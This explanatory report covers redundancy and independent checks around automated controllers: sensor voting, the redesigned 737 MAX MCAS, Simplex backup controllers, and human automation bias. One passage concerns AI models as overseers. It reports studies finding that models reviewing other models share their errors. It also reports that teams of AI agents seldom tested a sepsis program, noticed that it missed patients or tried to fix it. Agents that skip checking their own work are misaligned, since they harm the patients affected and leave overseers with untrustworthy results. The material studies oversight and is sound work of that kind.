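In the car example, controllers that use different subsets of the signals act differently when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. A controller that uses only the light would drive on, and one that uses only the view of the road would brake. Asking the expert what to do at that moment shows which controller is right. Asking about an empty road would not help tell them apart.

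Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, far too many to try. The program therefore gives each input its own score and estimates all the scores together from a limited number of tests. This assumes that each input's contribution can be judged separately.

On two simple control tasks, the search that used trial runs needed just tens of them to perform nearly as well as a controller that had never received the misleading input. The search that used expert queries also helped, and it beat DAgger, an established method in which the expert keeps labeling the situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers to earn similar rewards on one task and tens of thousands on the other. Both searches also beat plain dropout, which uses every input after training.

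The three Atari games were harder. Trial runs improved performance on all of them, but expert queries were ineffective, probably because agreeing with an expert is not quite the same as scoring points. The method also needs inputs that each describe one thing. Pixels don't, so another network first had to compress each image into 30 to 50 numbers, which by itself reduced performance somewhat. Experts are not always available either, since nobody can endanger a real pedestrian to learn how a human driver would react, and trial runs can be just as dangerous.

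*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* applies the trial-run search to a simulated cube-passing robot. Six irrelevant cubes were on the table during training but not during the test. In the test, the ordinary controller succeeded 23 percent of the time, while the controller with the best subset of image features succeeded 82 percent of the time. With a randomly chosen subset, the success rate was 48 percent, so the search accounts for a little over half of the gain.

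Varying the demonstrations was simpler and worked even better. An ordinary controller succeeded 91 percent of the time when its demonstrations included one to six irrelevant cubes in varying places, with each number of cubes equally common. Success dropped to between 34 and 61 percent when the training favored crowded tables. Varied demonstrations work well if the developer can guess what will change, but the search works without that guess as long as trial runs can be scored.

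An eye tracker can provide some of the same information without any questions. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games. They then penalized the controller during training when the most active regions of its image network didn't match where the person had looked. Scores averaged 13 percent higher than with ordinary cloning, and 27 percent higher when the screen also showed the player's previous action. The controller needs no eye tracker after training. However, the method assumes that people look at what they act on, and it isn't designed to stop a controller from copying its own past actions.

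Developers who have only recordings must rely on assumptions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that without such assumptions, it is generally impossible to recover the expert's rule when there is a hidden disturbance. For example, the airline-pricing method of Shao and colleagues can go wrong, with no sign of it in the recordings, if a disturbance lasts longer than the developer assumed.

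### A missing signal and a false one

A tank controller that works when a sensor is missing can still act on a false reading. Suppose the water is 1 yard above its target, so the correct valve setting is 1.

| Training | Feet sensor missing | Feet sensor reads 1 yard too high | Yards sensor reads 1 yard too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| Each sensor hidden in 20% of cases | 0.57 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
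| Sensors hidden, and controller told which one is missing | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The last controller handles a missing sensor perfectly, but it still opens the valve 50 percent too far when either sensor reads a yard too high. Balanced training made false readings from the yards sensor more harmful, because the ordinary controller hardly used that sensor and so was little affected by them.

To detect the fault, the controller would have to compare its inputs and find that 6 feet and 1 yard can't both be right. Dropout doesn't train it to do this, because dropout blanks some inputs and leaves the rest correct and in agreement. Adding random errors to a reading, as in one version of the pen experiment, comes closer, because the controller does train on wrong values. But it then learns to rely less on that reading even when the reading is correct.

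When Liu and colleagues tested their racing car with failed sensors, they assumed the system had already detected the failure, and they adjusted the remaining inputs accordingly. Without a separate fault detector, nothing would trigger that adjustment. The faulty vane on Lion Air flight 610 kept sending readings, so a controller trained only to cope with missing sensors would have treated it as present.

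## How are independent checks built around a controller?

Engineers build independent checks by comparing signals outside the controller and deciding in advance what the system will do if those signals conflict. The check can be another sensor, a value calculated from other measurements, or a simple backup controller that takes over when the main one goes wrong. Such checks can catch false readings, which training for missing inputs mostly doesn't address. They work poorly when they share a weakness with the part they check, and experiments show that shared weaknesses are common even among separately designed parts.

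### Two sensors or three

Suppose the tank has two level gauges, and one reads 5 meters while the other reads 6. At least one of them is wrong, but the readings don't show which. Knowing that they disagree may be enough if the system has a safe state, since the controller can stop the pump.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems that compared the outputs of separate programs. In the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors calculated the commands for the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways also ran pairs of programs, and a disagreement turned the signals red.

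A third gauge lets the system keep running when one is wrong. If the three read 5.0, 6.0 and 6.1 meters, the controller can reject the 5.0 by majority vote because the other two nearly agree. It can also use the middle value, 6.0, without deciding which gauge is faulty. An average is worse because the bad gauge pulls it down to 5.7. If that gauge dropped to zero, the average would fall to about 4 meters while the middle value stayed at 6.0. As long as only one gauge is wrong, the middle value can't fall outside the range of the two good ones. But after one gauge fails, the system has only two left and can't tell which one is wrong if they disagree.

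### Calculating a reading from other sensors

A second gauge isn't always necessary. *Analytical redundancy* means checking a sensor against a value computed from other sensors and a model of the system. For the tank, the model is the material balance, and a program could apply it once an hour:

1. Take the gauge reading from an hour ago.
2. Add the change implied by the flows, which is (inflow − outflow) × 1 hour ÷ floor area.
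3. Subtract the current gauge reading.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

With the tank's usual flows, the level rises 1 meter an hour. A working gauge shows that rise, so the difference is within 22 centimeters of zero, the flow sensors' error. If the gauge is jammed, the difference is about 1 meter, so a threshold of 50 centimeters separates the two cases. Even if the float jams partway through an hour, the alarm sounds more than an hour before the tank overflows.

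The method misses some faults. Because each calculation starts from the gauge's own reading, a gauge that falls behind by 10 centimeters an hour never triggers the alarm, although it is wrong by 2.4 meters after a day. The program also can't detect a jammed float while the inflow and outflow are equal, because the correct reading is then constant too. When the alarm does go off, it doesn't identify the fault, since a leaking tank or a bad flow sensor can produce the same difference as a jammed float. Stopping the pump is a reasonable response to all three, but a repair crew would have to find out which one had occurred.

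### False alarms and missed faults

Choosing a threshold involves a compromise. Suppose that when the sensors are working, the hourly difference is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. The program makes 8,760 checks a year. The table compares three thresholds, using a partial fault that makes the gauge fall behind by 35 centimeters an hour.

| Threshold | False alarms | Chance of detecting the partial fault at each check |
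|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 24 a year | 69% |
| 40 cm | One every two years | 31% |
| 50 cm | One every 200 years | 7% |

All three thresholds detect a complete jam almost every time, so the lowest one improves detection only of smaller faults. If the float jams once in 1,000 days, the lowest threshold gives the plant about 65 false alarms for every real jam.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring the difference to persist. If the 30-centimeter alarm sounds only after two large differences in a row, random errors trigger it about once in 16 years. But this also delays the alarm by another hour when the fault is real, and the tank overflows after three hours.

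### When both sensors fail together

Redundancy is worth much less if one cause can disable several sensors. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 missions. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one mission in a million. Now suppose 5 percent of each sensor's failures come from something that strikes both, such as ice or a lost power supply. Then

chance that both fail = 0.05 × 1/1,000 + (0.95 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 51 in a million.

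That is about fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because a vote among three is unreliable when two or more fail, which would happen in about 53 missions in a million. Reducing the shared part from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the figure for two sensors to 11 in a million. Making each sensor twice as reliable would lower it only to about 25.

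Shared causes also complicate decisions about where to put backup sensors. *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing the backups that most help a trained controller within a limited budget. Testing every combination of failed sensors would take too long, so the method runs the controller with one or two sensors missing and estimates the rest. It found the best set in all four simulated tasks that were small enough to check exhaustively. For a simulated robot arm, the average score was 22.3 without backups, 29.4 with the chosen set and 30.4 with a backup for every sensor, which would have exceeded the budget.

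The method assumes that a backup squares the chance of losing a reading, which is true only if the two sensors fail independently. If a sensor fails 10 percent of the time and 5 percent of those failures have a cause that disables both sensors, the chance of losing both rises from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. If a sensor fails once in 1,000 missions, the same share of common failures multiplies the chance of losing both by about fifty. Independence therefore matters more when the sensors are more reliable. The simulated sensors also read zero when they failed, so the method doesn't deal with a sensor that keeps sending a plausible false reading.

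### Programs with the same mistakes

Identical copies of a program contain the same errors, so engineers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote on the results. This multiplies reliability only if the teams make different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests.

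Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 tests on which two or more failed. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and a California program failed on all of the same tests. If those two had been independent, they would probably never have failed together.

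About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student missed a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute the first mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry, and don't blame the specification for either. They also suggest that some parts of any problem may be harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places, but they leave that explanation for later research.

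Knight and Leveson's result shows that a designer can't calculate the benefit of N-version programming by multiplying failure rates. They don't conclude that the method never works, because all the programmers were students and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and all solved the same problem. In their later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accuse some supporters of the method of misrepresenting their work.

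### The redesigned MCAS

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing added several independent checks to MCAS, the function that had pushed the nose down on a false reading from one vane. The FAA (2020), in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes the new design. Each flight control computer now receives readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and applies these rules:

- If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight.
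- If they differ by less, the computer uses the middle of three values, which are the two readings and the value it chose last time.
- MCAS can move the stabilizer nose-down by at most 2.5 degrees in total each time the angle becomes too high. Releasing the trim switches no longer resets it.
- If the stabilizer moves so far that pilots might soon be unable to control the aircraft with the column alone, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight.

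Boeing chose a limit of 5.5 degrees to allow for normal sensor error and for differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The readings in the accidents were about 21 and 59 degrees apart, which would have been far over the limit. Two sensors are enough here because MCAS can safely switch off if they disagree, since the aircraft doesn't need it in normal flight.

The computer takes the middle value of the left vane's reading, the right vane's reading and the last value it used, so this isn't a vote among three sensors. It protects against a vane that swings back and forth. If the right vane stays at 4 degrees, the left swings between 1 and 7, and the last value was 4, the computer keeps using 4.

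The new design can still rely on one vane. If the system detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS continues using the other, with nothing to compare it with. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and the limits on movement would still apply.

Boeing also had the two flight control computers check each other's stabilizer commands. If the commands differ for a total of one second, a computer can block the other's output. The standby computer deliberately uses the same data as the active one for this comparison, so the check can reveal a faulty chip but not a faulty vane. During test flights, small differences between the computers' inputs triggered a warning light unnecessarily, and Boeing had to revise the software.

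### An arbiter between pilot and automation

Two vanes of the same design, exposed to the same weather, could agree on a wrong angle, and the redesigned MCAS would accept it. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, propose a version that adds analytical redundancy by estimating the angle of attack in two ways, one based on the aircraft's motion through the air and the other on a model of its lift at a given speed and altitude. It keeps an estimate only if the two methods agree, and it accepts a vane's reading only if the reading is close to that estimate. If neither vane passes, the automation has no data, so it does nothing.

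Curran and colleagues call this an arbiter because it determines whether the pilot or the automation should control the aircraft's pitch. If the accepted readings show that a stall is near, the automation pushes the nose down, repeatedly if necessary. Otherwise the pilot keeps control.

In simulations, the arbiter prevented a crash in every test with a false sensor reading. When the pilot caused the stall, it also left more time to recover than Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which pushes the nose down just once. With the aircraft pitched up 50 degrees, the pilot had 5.6 seconds to respond with either the arbiter or the original MCAS, but 3.9 seconds with the redesign.

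The simulations used a scripted pilot and a reconstruction of MCAS from public information, so these times are only a rough guide to a real aircraft. The estimates also may not be fully independent. One uses speed and altitude, and on Lion Air flight 610 the false vane reading corrupted the captain's readings of both. If the arbiter accepted a false angle, repeated nose-down commands would again be possible. Boeing's limit of one such command protects the aircraft even when the check fails.

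### A simple controller in reserve

A sensor check can't help if the readings are right but a learned controller responds badly to them. Proving that a large neural network will always behave safely is usually infeasible, but proofs are much easier for a short, conventional control program. The *Simplex architecture* therefore combines three parts, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

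The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for it to recover. Suppose the tank's pump takes 12 minutes to stop because a valve closes slowly. The level rises at up to 1 meter an hour, so it can rise another 20 centimeters after the stop command. If the rim is at 8 meters, the monitor must switch by the time the level reaches 7.8 meters, whatever the learned controller is about to do.

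Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 meter of its path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). Before the robot drove, they calculated the positions and headings from which a simple path-following program could bring it back safely. Twenty times a second, a monitor predicted where the main controller's next command would take the robot. If the robot could not recover from there, the simple program took over until the robot was safely back near the path.

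The robot stayed within the 1-meter limit in all 4,000 simulated runs with a three-second steering fault, even though the monitor looked only one step ahead. The real robot was much harder to protect. The table adds up the results from circular tracks of three sizes, with three versions of the backup.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Takeovers by the backup | Times the robot broke the limit | Greatest distance from the path |
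|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof assumed simplified physics, without effects such as wheel slip. It was correct for that model, but the real robot had to look further ahead to make up for the difference. This also makes the backup take over sooner, sometimes when the main controller would have recovered by itself.

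With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the same arrangement protected the robot while a controller trained by behavioral cloning drove it. This is direct evidence that a conventional program can protect a learned controller on real hardware, though the test covered only one robot and one simple safety rule.

The monitor also had a trade-off between false alarms and missed faults, because it used nearby points on the route to estimate how sharply the path curved. Using few points made it sensitive to noise and caused unnecessary takeovers, while using many could hide a sharp bend. The monitor relied on the robot's estimate of its own position to judge safety. If that estimate were wrong by 2 meters, the monitor could approve a command that took the robot into the road, and the backup would follow the wrong path too.

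One way to keep a backup from sharing the controller's faults is to give it different sensors or methods. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends this because several copies of a learned component can all have the same faults.

### A deployed example

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car that uses NVIDIA's software, has a related arrangement. An AI model uses sensor data to plan the car's path, and a conventional program runs alongside it as a safety system, according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. NVIDIA's product brief for its Halos safety system shows how the two can work together. The car follows the AI model's path if it passes the safety checks and otherwise follows a fallback path from the conventional program.

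Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessor, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. That is weak evidence that the backup works well, because the award also covers how well the car protects people in a crash. Figures for how often the conventional program overrides the AI model, and how often it does so unnecessarily, would be much better evidence, but Kani gives neither.

### Is a second AI model an independent check?

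A second AI model is usually only a partly independent check, because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to produce several versions of a program, and that people have begun to experiment with this again. People also use models to review other models' work. Both practices raise the question of whether errors are independent, which Knight and Leveson tested.

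Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and a reviewer misses 10 percent of those errors. Then 1 percent of all answers are wrong and get through. If the reviewer instead misses 60 percent of the errors because it would have made the same mistakes, 6 percent of all answers are wrong and get through. The reviewer could have an excellent record on other work and still be a poor check on this model.

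Several studies have found that models' errors overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of model, built to score written work. The language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors, and the vendors' more advanced versions didn't solve the problem.

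*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share blind spots. The study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

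A second model can still help if it has a different job or different evidence. In Shin's radiology experiment, a model told to look for omissions caught all 24 dangers that the first had left out. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how models check one another. They gave the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team used the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

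In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a limit on the average cost. Meeting both was impossible. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs:

| Model | Difference in share of sepsis cases caught, team minus single agent |
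|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each programmer was responsible for one part, and none was responsible for the complete program. In the researchers' statistical analysis across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix.

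Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers didn't reliably help. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it. This safety lead used the same model as the rest of the team, so its value came from its task and authority, not from a different way of thinking.

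These results have limits. Because the two goals conflicted, a team with a lower score may have chosen to save money rather than missed a danger. Another AI model classified the agents' behavior after learning how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgments. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points, and failure to check explained them less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

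### What the rules require

Aviation and industrial safety rules limit the effects a single failure may have, and redundancy is a way to meet those limits. In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA required that the aircraft be able to continue its flight and land safely after one vane fails. It also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a special procedure. A 2007 FAA standard requires certain wires to be far enough apart that one wiring failure can't create a hazard. The MAX didn't meet it, so Boeing had to reroute wires in 12 areas.

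In IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, a *hardware fault tolerance* of 1 means that the system still performs its safety function after any one hardware fault. More demanding safety levels generally require higher fault tolerance, and designers must also account for common-cause failures.

Rules for learned components are still developing. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering, notes that aviation guidance calls for independent verification of learned components. It also cites an assessment in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

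Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Companies may meet this requirement through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but redundancy isn't compulsory. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, so Article 15 doesn't directly govern the driving system in a car like the CLA.

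## What keeps human operators checking?

A human check reduces risk in proportion to the failures it catches, so it removes none when the operator's display draws on the same faulty sensor as the controller. Experiments suggest that operators catch more failures when they have seen the automation fail in training, when a display shows how far to trust it in each case, or when they have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Most of these experiments were small, and some measures help with one kind of failure but not another. Giving operators more practice or adding a second crew member has helped little.

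How much risk a check removes depends on both the operator's attention and the information the operator receives. Suppose half of a plant's failures come from sensors that also feed the operator's display, so the operator misses them, and the operator catches a third of the rest. The check removes a sixth of the risk. Raising the catch rate to 82 percent, the better figure in the 1993 flight simulation, would increase that to 41 percent, but training could not raise it above 50 percent. An independent display would double the reduction from a sixth to a third, even if the operator were no more attentive.

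Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that operators must both understand when to intervene and have enough control to do so. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 had the controls to stop MCAS but did not understand when to use them.

### Measures that change little

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the experiments they reviewed that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that both experts and novices show it. Practice with automation that works may even teach operators not to check, since each uneventful session is more evidence that they won't find anything wrong.

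Moving the automated display to where operators were already looking did not stop them from missing failures in Duley and colleagues' experiment. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in the 2000 simulator study.

According to Skitka, the researchers in that study also tried different kinds of training and a prompt to verify the automated aid's recommendations. Lessons about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong recommendation appears on the screen, where it can remind people of the lesson, while nothing appears when the aid misses an event.

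### Letting trainees see the automation fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and other readings. Each reading disappeared after 10 seconds, so the clicks showed what each student had looked at and when.

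The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training.

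When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The warned students had apparently learned from one miss during the test what the others had learned in training.

For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the two groups did equally badly. Missed alarms had made students look around more when the aid gave no alarm, but not more suspicious when it named a fault. An earlier experiment by the same researchers had the opposite result. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look around more when there was no alarm.

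Training therefore has to include each kind of failure it is meant to prepare people for, so it can't prepare them for kinds nobody has thought of. It also can't help everyone, since about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to refute it.

Each group had about a dozen people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap at the first miss is too large to put down to chance. The test also came straight after training, and an operator who next sees a failure two years later may have gone back to old habits.

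One way to keep operators checking is to stage failures regularly during their work. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 cycles and the plant adds a realistic drill once in 100. An operator who checks every cycle will find a real or staged failure about once in 91 cycles, which removes much of the reason to stop checking. The drills have to resemble real failures, but operators must not come to assume that a real failure is a drill.

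### Answering for the result

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias. An employer can make operators accountable in the same way without buying equipment, but not every study has reproduced the result.

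Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on the 25 airline pilots in their 1998 study, but it made no significant difference, perhaps because airline pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can't add much. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

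*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested weaker interventions that an employer might put in a user manual. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received only general information about it, some also learned that it could make errors, and some were reminded that the decision was their responsibility. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder did not. People who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

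A reminder of responsibility may be weaker than the prospect of having to answer for a result. The warning worked here, but Bahner's students had also received a warning, and most of those with no other preparation missed the first silent failure. People choosing applicants have a recommendation in front of them to check, but when a system fails to raise an alarm, nothing prompts the operator to start checking.

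### Showing how confident the aid is

An aid that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be much less reliable in some cases than in others. Suppose it is right in 98 percent of 80 easy cases and 58 percent of 20 hard ones, and a person working alone is right 75 percent of the time. Someone who knows only the overall figure should always follow the aid, and will be right in 90 of the 100 cases. Someone who can tell which cases are hard can use their own judgment in those and follow the aid in the rest. If they are as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones, they will be right in about 93 cases and make about a third fewer errors.

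In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether 30 instructor pilots did better when they could see how a decision aid's confidence changed. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network-based aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely than the others.

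Pilots who had the confidence display were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, which required watching what the aircraft did. This is better evidence of checking than the stall results, because a pilot could have avoided some stalls just by obeying the display.

### A traffic light for medical advice

Qazi and colleagues tried something similar with language models, after their 2025 trial showed that planted errors misled even physicians with AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

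One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a colored light for each recommendation. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the light works:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The system averages the three ratings.
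3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers for the quality of the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Physicians with the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the 2025 trial, planted errors had lowered scores by about 14 points, so the light may offset about half the loss. The comparison is rough because the physicians and the version of ChatGPT differed.

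The physicians with the light also saw ChatGPT's test accuracy, and no group in the trial received only one of the two. Some of the gain could therefore come from the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which would be much easier to provide than three extra models.

### Is the light the next single signal?

A higher score doesn't show that physicians checked more. They may have studied the case whenever the light was red, or rejected red recommendations and accepted the rest without much thought. Both habits raise the score as long as the light is usually right. The two habits lead to different results when ChatGPT is wrong and the light is orange or green, so those are the cases to examine. The registration includes a plan to compare the effect across colors.

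Even a light that physicians trust too much can reduce errors. Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and physicians without a light accept 7 of the 10 wrong answers. With the light, they accept 30 percent of the wrong answers marked red but 90 percent of the unmarked ones, because they no longer check answers that aren't marked. If the light turns red for 8 of the 10, physicians accept about 4 wrong answers instead of 7, so patients are better off even though physicians now rely on the light as their single signal. With these figures, the light does more harm than good only if it turns red for fewer than a third of the wrong answers. Red lights on correct answers would raise that threshold.

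The light turns red for fewer wrong answers if the three models rating ChatGPT's advice share its mistakes. One of them, GPT-5.1, is the model that gave the advice, and the other two may share some of its errors. If the light turned red for only 4 of the 10 wrong answers, 6.6 would get through and most of the benefit would be lost.

The light probably did better in this respect in the trial than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors, and a model can find a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. Averaging the ratings can also hide a useful disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85 percent and the three ratings were 100, 100 and 60, the average would be 87 and the light would be orange, even though one model's rating was far lower than the others. Showing all three ratings would make the disagreement visible.

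Confidence ratings can also fail in unfamiliar cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, describes work by Maximin Lange and colleagues, who noticed that a model could give a patient unlike any in its training data the same confidence score as a textbook case. Physicians would most need a light based on such scores for unfamiliar patients, but it would be least informative in those cases.

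### Deciding before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Operators who see the system's answer first may never find out that they would have disagreed. One remedy is to have them write down their own judgment beforehand. Any disagreement then shows up in the record, much as a second gauge can reveal a fault in the first.

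People who form their own judgment first sometimes abandon it after seeing the machine's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers that 46 physicians gave with and without a language model. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with the model. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64 percent of the time, but those who had been right abandoned their answer 35 percent of the time when the model was wrong.

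These physicians could partly distinguish good advice from bad, since they deferred to the model almost twice as often when it was right. But about a third of the time they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. To test whether answering alone first protected them, the study would need a second group that saw the model's answer from the start.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that comes closer to this comparison. Physicians saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and in both cases they diagnosed better than with conventional resources. Deciding first is a reasonable precaution, but the trial doesn't suggest that physicians need to do so to benefit from AI.

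The AI's opinion also has to stay independent of the physician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's views can push a model's answer in either direction. A physician who includes a suspected diagnosis in the question may get the same diagnosis back. To prevent this, the system would have to store the physician's answer and hide it from the model until the model has answered.

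### Watching the driver

In a partly automated car, the driver remains responsible while the car steers and brakes, so manufacturers often install systems that monitor the driver. Some detect the force of a hand on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car warns them, and some cars eventually slow down or switch the assistance off.

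Sensors that detect hands on the wheel and cameras that track the eyes measure only indirectly whether a driver is checking. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. A camera would detect a driver looking at the phone, but would miss one who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

An attention monitor also reacts only after attention has lapsed. A car traveling at 108 kilometers an hour covers 150 meters in the five seconds a system might wait before its first warning. Monitoring can shorten long lapses but does little about a brief lapse at a dangerous moment.

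In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the checks on drivers who use Autopilot. The following April, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses Tesla as its case study of how users contribute to automation bias, and treats technical design and organizations as separate influences. A camera that watches the driver mainly addresses the user's influence.

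### Proposals for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep users from approving an agent's requests without reading them. Developers could add friction at chosen points to make users stop and think, and design displays that help them catch up with what the agent is doing. Employers could rotate supervisors, train them to recognize fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. These proposals draw on research into older kinds of automation and still need trials with AI agents.

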